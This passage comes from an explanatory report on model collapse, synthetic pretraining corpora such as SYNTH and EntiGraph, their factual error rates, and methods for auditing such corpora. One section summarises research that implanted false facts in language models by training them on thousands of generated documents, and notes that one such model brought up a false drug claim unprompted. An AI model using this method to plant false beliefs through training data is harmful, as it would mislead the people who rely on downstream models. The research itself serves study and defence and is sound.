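For linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues calculated the error exactly. The first model's error is σ²d / (T − d − 1), where σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of inputs and T the number of examples per round. With replacement, the error after n rounds is n times as large. With accumulation, it is only this many times as large:

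1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

By round n, the newest data makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise adds 1/n² to the squared error. The sum of these additions over all rounds never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Training data | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output, same amount each round | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's output, growing amount | about 2.9 | about 5.2 |
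| Original data and all output so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. Even in the best case, later models are worse than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

The same sum applies to the 1% claim. If the developer keeps the original 200 documents and adds 200 in each round, the claim cannot vanish. Its share still averages 1%, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.6 percentage points after any number of rounds. Accumulation also preserves errors, so a false claim that starts in 40% of the documents stays near 40%.

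Accumulating data may not preserve every detail, however. In an experiment with images of faces, it greatly slowed the rise in error, and the later models still produced the main differences between faces. But they no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories.

### How a small synthetic share can limit progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a single round of training. They also studied linear regression, but assumed that synthetic examples follow a different rule from real ones. When the dataset is large compared with the number of inputs, the error is roughly:

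σ²d / n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p the synthetic share, and c² the average squared difference between the synthetic and real answers. More data shrinks only the first term, so with a fixed synthetic share the error cannot fall below the second.

Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs. With 10,000 real examples, the error is about 0.01, and with 100,000 it is about 0.001. If 10% of the examples are synthetic, the floor is 0.01, so 100,000 examples reduce the error only to about 0.011. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.0001, which hardly matters until the dataset approaches a million examples. Dohmatob and colleagues stress that even 1% can cause strong model collapse, which is true in their formula, but the resulting loss may be too small to notice.

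Their language experiment used GPT-2 models and another set of AI-written children's stories. The models improved more slowly with additional data when a larger share of the data was synthetic. The researchers expect the improvement to level off eventually, but it did not do so in the experiment. In a separate test on synthetic data alone, larger models did better than smaller ones with less than about 10 billion tokens and worse with more than about 30 billion.

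Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound is compatible with this floor because the two models involve different kinds of error. In the accumulation model, each generation adds random noise, which a larger sample in each round would reduce. In Dohmatob and colleagues' model, the synthetic data is wrong in a consistent direction, so more of it does not help. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also studied whether error grows without limit over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues studied whether it approaches zero as one dataset grows.

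Models make both kinds of error when they rewrite claims. Their random omissions resemble the noise, while their tendency to drop hedges resembles the consistent mismatch. Suppose the evidence for a claim deserves a certainty of 4 on a ten-point scale, but a generator always writes it with a certainty of 6. A model that learns the average from a corpus with 30% such text arrives at 4.6. Its squared error is p²c² = 0.3² × 2² = 0.36.

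### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers often disagree about collapse because they use the word for different things. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some define collapse as a rise in average error, which can mean any rise, a catastrophic rise or growth without limit. Others define it as a change in the content of the output, such as the loss of rare examples, the loss of all variety or the appearance of invented material. One defines it as a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

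Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on data that included its own output. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues think error is unlikely to grow without limit, because developers keep old data and improve their filters. They expect models to lose some rare content but cannot say how much or how fast. Two of the four, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent.

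They also argue that total collapse would take an extremely long time. In the simple resampling model, the number of rounds before collapse grows with the sample size, so with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before it happened. Even if language as a whole takes that long to collapse, one round of sampling can remove a claim that appears in only a few documents.

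Two gaps in the theory matter for claims. First, the results on accumulating data concern average error, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of none that connect the loss of rare content to how data accumulates. Second, developers usually train on a selection from the accumulated data. Error appears to stabilise in experiments with such selections, but as of early 2025 nobody had proved that it must.

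### Mixing synthetic and web text at scale

The experiments described so far used small models and narrow datasets. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports a much larger test by Feiyang Kang and colleagues at Meta and Virginia Tech. They trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of data. They judged each model by its loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts unseen text.

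Large training runs on a mix of one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than runs on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone did not bring this speedup. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

Synthetic textbooks, which the generator wrote from short outlines, did less well. Training on them alone gave clearly higher loss than training on web text. A model with a billion parameters benefited from a one-third share of textbooks, but only after about 20 billion tokens. For small runs, the best share was often below 5%.

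Kang and colleagues also extrapolated their results to unlimited data and model size, and estimated a lower minimum loss for the mixtures than for web text alone. This need not contradict Dohmatob and colleagues' floor, which applies when the real training data comes from the same distribution as the test data. In Kang's experiments, the web pages were unfiltered and the test covered 15 sources of varied English text, so rephrased pages could supply something the raw ones lacked. It is unclear what that was, because raw web text was closer to the test material in word frequencies.

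The experiment covers one round of training and measures only loss. Like the benchmark scores for FinePhrase, loss does not show whether claims stay accurate when pages are rephrased.

### What verification can repair

Developers can also check synthetic examples before training on them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a yes-or-no task in which a generator gives the wrong label with probability p. A verifier then keeps a fraction φ of the correct labels and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the next model learns the right rule as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering. This holds if p is below:

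p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Without a useful verifier, ψ equals φ and the limit is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises the limit to 75%. Above the limit, the model learns the opposite of the right rule.

To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its first answer was within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it chose was that accurate for only 19.2%. A new model trained on 10 million of the first model's unchecked answers did worse than the first model. When a perfect verifier checked the answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

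The second experiment used news summaries written by Llama-2, scored by how many words matched a human summary. Training on the 12.5% with the best scores produced a better model than training on the entire human-written set. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but selecting summaries with Llama-3 worked hardly better than selecting them at random, and worse than selecting them with Llama-2 itself, so a stronger model is not always a better verifier.

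The theory assumes that the verifier judges each example independently, but this assumption fails when many texts share a faulty source. If every text faithfully repeats a wrong figure from one web page, a verifier that compares the texts with that page removes none of them.

### Fresh data, shared models and training order

Theoretical work from 2026 examines more realistic training arrangements. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analyse a simple next-word model that receives new real data in every round. If a fraction α of each round's n examples is real and the rest comes from the previous model, the long-run error is the first model's error divided by:

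1 − ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − α)²

For large n, the nth model's error is 1.3 times the first model's when 50% of the training data is real, about twice when 30% is real, and more than five times when 10% is real. With no real data, the nth model's error is n times the first model's.

These figures assume a constant sample size. If the sample size keeps growing and the share of real data stays above some minimum, the error eventually falls to zero. This can happen even if the real share slowly declines, provided the samples grow quickly enough. The error has no floor here, unlike in Dohmatob and colleagues' result, because the synthetic data improves along with the model. A generator that consistently drops hedges would not improve in this way.

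Bakshi and Chakraborty also calculate the effect of filtering out AI text. Suppose half the available pages are human-written, and a detector misses 31% of AI pages, as Pangram did with the news articles, but never flags a human page. Filtering then raises the human share from 50% to about 76%. This reduces the random error, but human pages can also contain false claims.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents models that learn from one another as a network, with arrows from each text source to the models that train on it. A model collapses if it learns from models that have no direct or indirect link to a stable source. In one example, a model trains on both stable data and the output of a second model, which trains only on its own output, and both models collapse.

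A stable source can be natural data or a model that no longer changes. The theory assumes that such a model originally learned from a fair sample of real data. A generator used in practice may not have, so it can be stable and still inaccurate. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which rephrased the web text that several developers share, would count as stable. Models trained on that text could avoid collapse and still learn the same distortions.

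The order of training may also matter. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, find that mixing real and synthetic examples leaves an error floor like the one in Dohmatob and colleagues' analysis. Training on the synthetic examples first and the real ones afterwards avoids this floor, because enough real data can correct what the model learned earlier. Current practice does not strictly follow this order, since the last part of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining still included synthetic web text. The result also comes from linear regression, not language models, and the real data would correct only the claims it covers.

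### False claims and lost variety

Collapse usually develops over generations, but a false claim can spread in one. GPT-3 learned "vegetative electron microscopy" in a single training run, when little or no text on the web came from language models. Suppose all of the roughly 190 K2-Horizon texts on a question repeat a wrong number from a shared page, with one wrong token in each. The error would then affect about 6 in every 100 billion tokens of the document-based text. No measure of average loss would detect this, and a benchmark would detect it only if it included a question about that number.

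Loss of variety can still make a false claim harder to correct. Only 3.2% of the supportive and critical citations in the β amyloid literature were critical. If a generator wrote 50 texts on the subject, each with a 3.2% chance of mentioning the criticism, the chance that none would mention it is 0.968⁵⁰, or about 20%. In that case, a model trained only on those texts would learn the disputed claim as settled, even though no text had misquoted a source.

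Some researchers call the broader effect knowledge collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes it as a continuous narrowing of ideas and credits recent theoretical work with linking it to model collapse. Narrowing can also happen without retraining, as it did when models repeatedly rewrote the texts about sweeteners.

An auditor can measure the variety of claims with the same formula as source concentration. Suppose 100 reports explain why a drug failed, and 60 blame the dose, 20 the choice of patients, 10 side effects and 10 the length of the trial. The sum of the squared shares is 0.42, and its inverse, the effective number of explanations, is about 2.4. If 90 of the next 100 reports blame the dose and 10 the choice of patients, the effective number falls to about 1.2. Every report may still be well written, so a quality score could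 stay the same or rise.

The effective number of claims detects narrowing but cannot show whether the remaining claims are true. It is 1 if 100 reports all give the correct figure for a trial, and also 1 if they all copy the same wrong figure.

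## What published synthetic corpora contain and what their models learn

A developer who wants a model to know certain facts can plan for single-source dependence rather than try to avoid it. For example, PleIAs built the SYNTH corpus mainly from Wikipedia by choosing a limited set of articles and having models restate each passage about 100 times, then trained new models on that corpus alone.

### One encyclopedia restated 100 times

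About 50,000 of the 58,698 seed articles come from a list of "vital articles" that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. The designers used every section of the 10,000 most important articles but only the introductions of the next 40,000. They also added 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly on cooking, and 130 other documents.

As *It's All Training* explains, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote examples of questions, reasoning and answers in about 81,000 calls. The team used these examples to train smaller models, which then wrote the main part of the corpus in three steps:

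1. One model reads a seed passage and writes a question about it. Random settings determine the type of question, its difficulty, its language and the kind of person asking.
2. A search tool finds the most similar passage elsewhere in the seed set.
3. A second model reads the question and both passages, then writes out its reasoning and an answer.

Other parts of the pipeline produce arithmetic problems, creative writing, multiple-choice questions, and answers that cite retrieved passages. The corpus has 77.9 million texts and nearly 80 billion tokens, or about 1,000 for every token of seed text.

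Wikipedia supplies almost all the seeds, so the effective number of websites is close to 1. The effective number of articles is in the thousands, but many claims come from only one article. About a fifth of the corpus is in languages other than English, but its designers acknowledge that English seeds shaped this part too. A French and a German text that agree may therefore both restate the same English passage. All the texts come from small models, most of which learned the task from Gemini's examples.

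The designers had a reason to keep the base narrow, since a small model can hold only so many facts and its developer may prefer to choose them. They cite experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which training on seven parts junk to one part useful text cut a model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20.

### A factual test with Wikipedia as the answer key

The team tested what the models had learned by asking "What do you know about ...?" for each of 500 subjects from the seed articles. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split the answers into claims and marked each one as supported, contradicted or inconclusive based on the Wikipedia article. Precision is the share of supported claims among those that the article either supports or contradicts. For example, an answer with eight supported claims, two contradicted ones and ten inconclusive ones has a precision of 80%.

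The largest SYNTH model has 13 billion parameters and uses about one billion of them for each token. Its precision was 81.7%, slightly lower than that of two web-trained models in the same size class (82.6% and 82.9%), although *It's All Training* reports that SYNTH models have the best precision in every size class.

The SYNTH model did lead clearly on a stricter score that counts inconclusive claims as failures, with 46.3% against 33.4% and 38.3%. That score favours a model trained on the Wikipedia articles used to check the claims. A web-trained model may state a true fact it learned elsewhere, which counts as a failure if the Wikipedia article doesn't mention it.

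The team then asked questions about 600 subjects outside the seed list, matched to the original 500 by popularity and type. The comparison model was OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token. Precision in this table covers only the questions a model tried to answer.

| Model and subjects | Declined to answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH model, seed subjects | 19.8% | 81.8% |
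| SYNTH model, other subjects | 66.8% | 61.7% |
| SYNTH model, other subjects never named in the corpus | 74.2% | 55.2% |
| OLMoE, seed subjects | 0.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMoE, other subjects | 7.2% | 81.1% |
| OLMoE, other subjects never named in SYNTH | 11.9% | 77.5% |

The SYNTH model often declined to answer when it lacked knowledge, which is useful. Its designers trained it to do this by making about 20% of the training questions false, absurd or ambiguous, so that the right response was a correction, a refusal or a hedge. But when the model answered questions about an unfamiliar subject, the article contradicted more than a third of the model's checkable claims.

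OLMoE answered less cautiously than the SYNTH model. In its attempted answers on the 600 outside subjects, it made about 11 times as many supported claims and about four times as many contradicted ones. It had also trained on roughly 100 times as much text, which probably included many of the Wikipedia articles in the test. The comparison shows how narrow the SYNTH model's coverage is, but not what a web-trained model would learn from equally little training.

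Another problem is that Wikipedia supplied both the training material and the reference answers. If an article gives the wrong year for a treaty, a SYNTH model that repeats it is marked correct, and a model that gives the right year is marked wrong. The outside subjects don't solve this, because the judge checked those answers against Wikipedia too. The test can detect errors that a generator introduced when restating an article or that the trained model made when recalling the text, but not errors that were already in the article.

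### Factual errors in the generated text

The SYNTH test measured model outputs after training. Two other projects checked the training text itself, and one constrained its generator much less.

In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to get more out of a fixed set of web pages without help from a stronger model. They found pairs of pages on similar subjects and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the second page when given the first. They then had it write new pages based on ones from the same collection, with no instructions about what to preserve.

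One seed was a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego. Its author thought Café Lestat had good beans but average baristas who couldn't make excellent espresso. One synthetic page based on it reversed that judgement, calling the café a "stand-out" and its baristas "amazing".

To estimate how often such pages contained factual errors, the researchers sampled 10,000 documents from each of three sources and had a model judge classify them. The last column excludes documents that had no clear factual content because they were mostly opinion or concerned private people or other things nobody could check.

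| Source | No clear factual content | No error found | Factual error | Errors among checkable documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 31.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Synthetic, smaller experiment | 34.4% | 50.5% | 15.1% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic, larger experiment | 31.9% | 59.4% | 8.7% | 12.7% |

The smaller experiment started with 10 billion tokens of real text and the larger one with 50 billion. Yang and colleagues say the factual quality of the larger experiment's synthetic text approaches that of real data, but its error rate was still almost five times as high.

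The judge received only the document and could check claims only against what it had learned in training, so it could miss errors about obscure subjects and errors in its own training data. It also gave each document a single label, so the rates don't show how many claims were wrong. The 1.8% error rate for ordinary web pages seems low, which suggests that the judge caught mainly obvious mistakes. The differences between the sources are more reliable than the rates because the same judge assessed all three, but it may have been more lenient with real pages if some were in its training data.

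The synthetic text improved the trained models despite its errors. Models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic pages had higher average accuracy on six question-answering tests than models given the same amount of training on repeated real pages. The averages were 50.0% and 47.7% in the smaller experiment, and 56.2% and 55.4% in the larger one. In the smaller experiment, even the score on a trivia test was higher with the mixture, at 25.9% compared with 22.5%. A developer who saw only these scores would have had no reason to suspect that 15% of the synthetic documents contained errors.

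If the synthetic pages averaged about 800 tokens, as the real ones did, each experiment produced 13 to 14 million pages with errors. The larger corpus had a lower error rate but more pages.

EntiGraph, which Zitong Yang also helped to develop, keeps the generator much closer to its sources, because each text describes links within one document. In the main experiment, GPT-4 expanded 265 articles and short books into 455 million tokens. Yang reports that the researchers themselves checked 150 random sentences. They classed 53% as subjective, which left only about 70 with checkable facts. They found that the source supported 94.4% of these (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 98.6%), so about four lacked support.

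A small error rate can still produce many unsupported sentences when the expansion is this large. At 25 tokens per sentence, the EntiGraph corpus would have about 18 million sentences, and nearly half a million of them would make unsupported factual claims. The original articles would have only about 52,000 sentences. The confidence interval allows for several times fewer unsupported sentences or about twice as many. Their effect depends on whether they repeat the same mistakes, because models also learn facts from such text through repetition.

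### Why restatement makes facts easier to learn

A model can train on a sentence and still fail to use the fact in it. One cause is the "reversal curse". A model that has seen only "Brunel designed the Clifton Suspension Bridge" has learned to produce the bridge's name after Brunel's, but it may fail when asked who designed the bridge, because that question requires the names in the opposite order. Training on another text that names the bridge first would teach the model that order too.

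Yang suggests that this is one reason training directly on the 265 source texts did not work. Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, had to answer multiple-choice questions about the texts without seeing them. It scored 39.5% before any extra training, slightly less after training on the originals, and 56.2% after training on the EntiGraph corpus. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the texts and 86.1% with them, so the smaller model still lacked much of their content.

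The variety of the restatements mattered as well as their number. When Yang's team used three fixed prompts to rephrase the articles repeatedly, accuracy rose more slowly with each added token than with EntiGraph. They stopped the rephrasing at 38 million tokens, so the experiment does not show where accuracy would have levelled off.

GPT-4 could also have added knowledge of its own. To test this, the team replaced it with Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as capable as the model being trained. Accuracy was lower but rose at the same rate as the corpus grew, and at 334 million tokens it passed the score GPT-4 gets without the texts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from restating the texts rather than from a stronger generator.

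In a larger comparison, the SYNTH team trained a 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH and an identical one on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia itself. The SYNTH model scored 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests and 24.3% on eight sets of open questions. The Wikipedia model scored 26.1% and 10.2%, even after extra training in answering questions.

Restatement is only part of the explanation. SYNTH consists largely of questions, reasoning and answers, so it resembles the tests much more than encyclopedia articles do. Removing the reasoning from SYNTH but keeping the questions and answers barely changed the multiple-choice score and lowered the score on open questions by 2.3 points. The generators may also have added knowledge that the articles lacked.

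### Implanting false facts

This method does not require the restated fact to be true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach models 24 false claims. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is about 350°F. For each claim, a generator wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and further trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

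The resulting models usually applied the claims in practical tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven, and in rough estimates that depended on them only indirectly. They also tended to defend the claims when another model argued against them over four turns. More thinking time made little difference for a different model designed for reasoning, which changed sides during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

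The method's success depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. It worked less reliably for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It worked best for false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted them.

Tests of the models' internal activity showed a similar pattern. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the activity each statement produced inside a smaller model. The classifiers identified most of the implanted claims as false, but missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of five plausible claims about earlier events. A new research finding is similar to a recent event, because if a corpus misstates it, the model may have no earlier knowledge that conflicts with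 the error.

Models typically began to answer in line with the false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. To test variety, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different prompts the generator used. Simple paraphrases of one description were enough to change answers to direct questions, but more varied documents made the model much more likely to apply the claim in indirect reasoning, which is consistent with the EntiGraph results.

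These thresholds don't transfer directly to pretraining. Half of the documents in this further training concerned a single claim, and they came after the model had learned almost everything else. In a pretraining corpus, restatements of a claim are spread among trillions of other tokens. K2-Horizon has about 190 texts per question, well below 2,000.

A model may need far fewer repetitions to learn a claim if it starts with no knowledge that contradicts it. The largest SYNTH model trained on only 50 billion of the nearly 80 billion tokens available, yet answered with 82% precision. If those tokens were a representative sample, it saw about 60 of the 100 planned questions and answers for each passage. The two experiments differ too much to give a common threshold, but together they suggest that a model would need less repetition to learn an error about an obscure subject than one that contradicts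 familiar facts.

Heavy repetition can also make a model bring up a claim unprompted. One set of documents falsely reported unanimous approval for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In one example, a model trained on them mentioned the drug when a user asked what to consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data reduced this tendency. It would be a particular problem in a model used to generate training text, because the model could insert the false claim into documents on other subjects.

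### Source credibility and warnings

To test whether apparent credibility affected the models, Slocum and colleagues had Claude revise the false documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody. All three had about the same effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but also made the documents more generic.

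The researchers began with poor documents that contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled "[Name Here]" placeholders. Making the documents more realistic also helped little, and much less than making them agree with one another and state the false claim more directly.

According to Slocum and colleagues, one earlier study suggested that models favour the more frequent of two conflicting claims, while another suggested that they can learn to trust documents that look reliable. The newer experiment does not settle the question, because all the documents about a claim supported it and the researchers never set many weak sources against a few strong ones. The results show that prestigious names add little when thousands of documents already agree, but not whether a model would follow 1,000 poor sources over ten good ones.

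Explicit warnings weakened models' belief in the most implausible claims but had little or no effect on the others. In one test, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the notice also listed which parts were false. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, a model easily identified them as false, but it apparently did not apply that judgement while training on them.

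A model that trained on the bixonimania preprints could therefore have learned their claims about the disease but not their warnings. For the same reason, adding a retraction notice to a paper may protect a model less than removing the paper from the corpus, although Slocum and colleagues did not test retractions.

One kind of warning did work when the researchers trained a model on conversations in which they told it that a set of claims was false and instructed it to pretend otherwise. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer repeated the claims. They suggest that it learned to play a role without changing its ordinary answers. A developer can use this method only for claims already known to be false, and deleting the text is usually simpler.

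### Which errors restatement strengthens

Suppose a seed passage contains 20 claims, one of them false, and a generator restates the passage 100 times, altering 5% of the claims at random in each version. Each of the 19 true claims then appears correctly about 95 times, and its five or so altered forms mostly differ from one another. The false claim also appears unaltered about 95 times. A model that learns from frequency will learn the false claim as well as the true ones.

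As in the rewriting experiments, errors that consistently go in the same direction do not cancel out either. If the generator turns "may cause" into "causes" in 60 of the 100 versions, the stronger claim outnumbers the original. Restatement dilutes scattered errors but reinforces errors in the seed and those the generator makes repeatedly. The unsupported sentences in the EntiGraph corpus would do little harm if they were all different, but much more if many of them made the same mistake. The check of 150 sentences was too small to show which was the case.

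Developers can reply that their generators write from a supplied source, and there is good evidence that this grounding reduces invention. The EntiGraph check found few unsupported sentences. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the share of synthetic pages unrelated to their seeds fell from 25.6% in the smaller run to 7.8% in the larger one, and the error rate fell too. But the generator had also trained on more real text in the larger run, so the closer link to the seed may explain only part of the drop in errors.

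The SYNTH team argues that EntiGraph does not enforce grounding strictly enough and can add claims that are not in the source. The published figures cannot show which method is more faithful, because the EntiGraph check examined sentences in the corpus, while the SYNTH test measured what models remembered after training.

A corpus can also teach a model to express doubt. The reasoning in SYNTH marks some statements as certain and others as uncertain, and models trained on it learned to use these marks. Wikipedia supported, on average, 50% of the largest model's claims when most marks in its reasoning expressed confidence and 41% when most expressed doubt. The marks are somewhat informative, but a reader could not rely on them to tell true claims from false ones.

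None of these methods corrects a false claim in the seed text. A judge that relies on its own knowledge might catch the error if the subject is well known, but probably not if the claim comes from a recent study. Choosing better seeds helps more. Wikipedia's vital articles attract many editors, so they probably contain fewer errors than random web pages, though SYNTH did not measure this.

Quality filters may score a restatement higher than its source. The SYNTH team scored 100 English documents from each of six corpora with a classifier that rates educational value from 0 to 5. SYNTH averaged 2.23 and Wikipedia 1.64. The questions and reasoning in the SYNTH documents may have made them look more instructive. Their factual content came largely from Wikipedia, so the higher score did not reflect better evidence.

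None of these projects traced claims to their root sources. EntiGraph checked sentences against the source texts, but not where those texts got their information. Yang and colleagues' judge labelled errors but did not trace their origin. SYNTH went back only as far as the Wikipedia article, which usually relies on other sources. If two seed articles took a figure from the same faulty report, the corpus could contain about 200 restatements of it, and SYNTH's test would count the figure as correct for both articles.

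## How to audit a synthetic training corpus

Researchers have tested most parts of such an audit separately, but nobody appears to have published one that both traces sampled documents to their root sources and tests their effect on a trained model. An auditor would sample documents, extract their claims, group equivalent claims and check each one against its cited passage. The auditor would then follow citations to root sources, measure how heavily the claims depend on a few of them, and search for contrary evidence that the corpus leaves out. Finally, the auditor would train models with and without the suspect text and compare them.

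### Three verdicts on each claim

Suppose a report states that a drug shortens hospital stays by 30% and cites a review that gives the same figure. The auditor must make three judgments about this claim, each requiring different evidence.

| Verdict | What the auditor compares | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The claim's scope, certainty and numbers with the cited passage | The cited passage |
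| Independently supported | The root sources behind all the citations | The full citation chains |
| True | The claim with the best evidence available | Data from outside the corpus |

The claim in the example is faithful to the review. If the review and every other source took the figure from one trial, the claim has only one independent source. If the trial's records show 3%, the claim is false even though the report copied the review's figure correctly. A claim can also be true but unfaithful to the source it cites.

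Auditors will often have to leave the third verdict open. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) measured factual errors in model output against one reference source for each task. They acknowledge that a different source could change the verdicts.

### Sampling documents

If a corpus has no records of its origin, the auditor first has to find out which parts came from models. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a batch of text by its variety of words, its loss of rare phrases and how much its predictability differs across three small models. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text, the tool flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples. A threshold set on a separate sample brought the rate to between 4% and 7% for all six kinds of text. The test was small, and most of the "clean" samples came from templates. Like Pangram,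 the tool does not measure the text's accuracy.

Once the auditor has a corpus to sample, the unit of sampling matters as much as the number of claims. Claims in the same report tend to be right or wrong together, because they share sources and a writer. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, known as the design effect, which is the same divisor as in the formula for correlated reports:

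design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

B is the number of claims sampled per report, and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same report. With 20 claims per report and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so a sample of 2,000 claims from 100 reports carries as much information as about 690 independent claims. If the auditor took five claims from each of 400 reports, the sample would still contain 2,000 claims but would carry as much information as about 1,430 independent ones.

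The loss can be larger in practice. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) compared sampling whole documents with sampling single sentences from a collection of 946 documents. Sampling whole documents cut the effective sample size by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1, depending on the score threshold.

In K2-Horizon, about 190 texts on each question come from the same eight pages, so an auditor should draw many questions and take one or two texts from each. Statistical corrections cannot fully make up for a sample with few groups of related texts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual standard errors are too small for such samples. If each category in the sample contains only one source, the auditor cannot measure how much sources differ.

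### Extracting and grouping claims

Most audits use a model to split text into atomic facts, short statements that a checker can verify one at a time. FActScore popularized this approach for biographies, and Ravichander and colleagues used it for that task. When splitting, the model can produce statements the text does not support or miss statements it contains.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, tested a fact extractor that uses different prompts for tables, lists and prose. On 500 Wikipedia articles, its precision was 94.1% and its recall was 87.6%, so it missed about one fact in eight. For facts in lists and tables, its recall was 82.4%, compared with 48.7% for a simpler extractor that ignored page structure. An auditor who uses the simpler kind could miss about half of the figures in a report's tables.

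The extracted statement also has to keep its qualifiers. If the extractor turns "may reduce errors among night-shift nurses" into "reduces errors", it introduces the distortion the audit is supposed to find. Storing the population, the certainty and the number as separate fields makes a lost qualifier easier to notice.

The auditor then groups statements that make the same claim in different words. Semantic deduplication, which developers use to shrink training sets, represents each text as a list of numbers and treats texts with similar numbers as near-duplicates. Researchers have mainly tested whether models train as well on the reduced data, which does not show whether the grouped texts agree on scope or certainty. The method would probably group "some streams" with "all streams". A model judge can split such groups, but the judges in Kaliutau's experiment often missed this kind of change.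 The auditor therefore needs human-labelled pairs to measure the grouping's error rate.

When a sample contains a suspicious claim, the auditor has to search the whole corpus for other versions of it to learn how often it occurs. Grouping similar claims within the sample is not enough, because a sample can miss a claim that appears in many documents. If 1,000 documents in a corpus of 10 million state a claim, a random sample of 2,000 documents has only an 18% chance of including any of them.

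### Checking claims against the cited passage

Support classifiers decide whether a passage backs a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) trains a small one on examples that GPT-4 helped to write, because real errors are expensive to label. Onweller and colleagues cite a benchmark on which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached only about 80% macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. They calibrated their own judge on 50 to 100 manual reviews. When the judge tested whether a page was relevant, it received at most 5,000 characters of the page, so it missed anything further down a long article.

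Ravichander and colleagues compared their model-based checkers with human labels on 100 statements per task. The two agreed on 91% of statements from summaries, 92% from simplified texts and 83% from answers about historical meetings that never took place. These agreement rates alone are not enough to correct an error rate, because they don't separate missed errors from false alarms.

A full audit checks whether the source supports the facts in the rewritten text and whether the rewritten text keeps the facts in the source. For *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small models rewrite 4.6 million hospital notes, then checked a sample containing more than 10,000 facts. The original notes supported 90% of the facts in Llama-3.1 8B's rewrites, but the rewrites kept only 59% of the original facts, and only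 31% for long notes. An auditor who checked only the rewritten facts would have missed these omissions, which were the larger problem. The most common errors were misreadings of clinical context, followed by wrong measurements, confusion about time and invented claims.

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026), a project on medical training data, includes the audit closest to the one a research corpus needs. The project used GPT-OSS-120B to produce questions and answers from practice guidelines, exam questions and patient cases. A clinician reviewed 60 items from an early version and rejected 16.7%. With so few items, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 28%. Two model judges found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations.

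### Correcting for the judge's errors

An auditor who knows how often a judge is wrong can correct the total, though not the individual verdicts. The correction dates from 1978 and comes from medical testing. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges:

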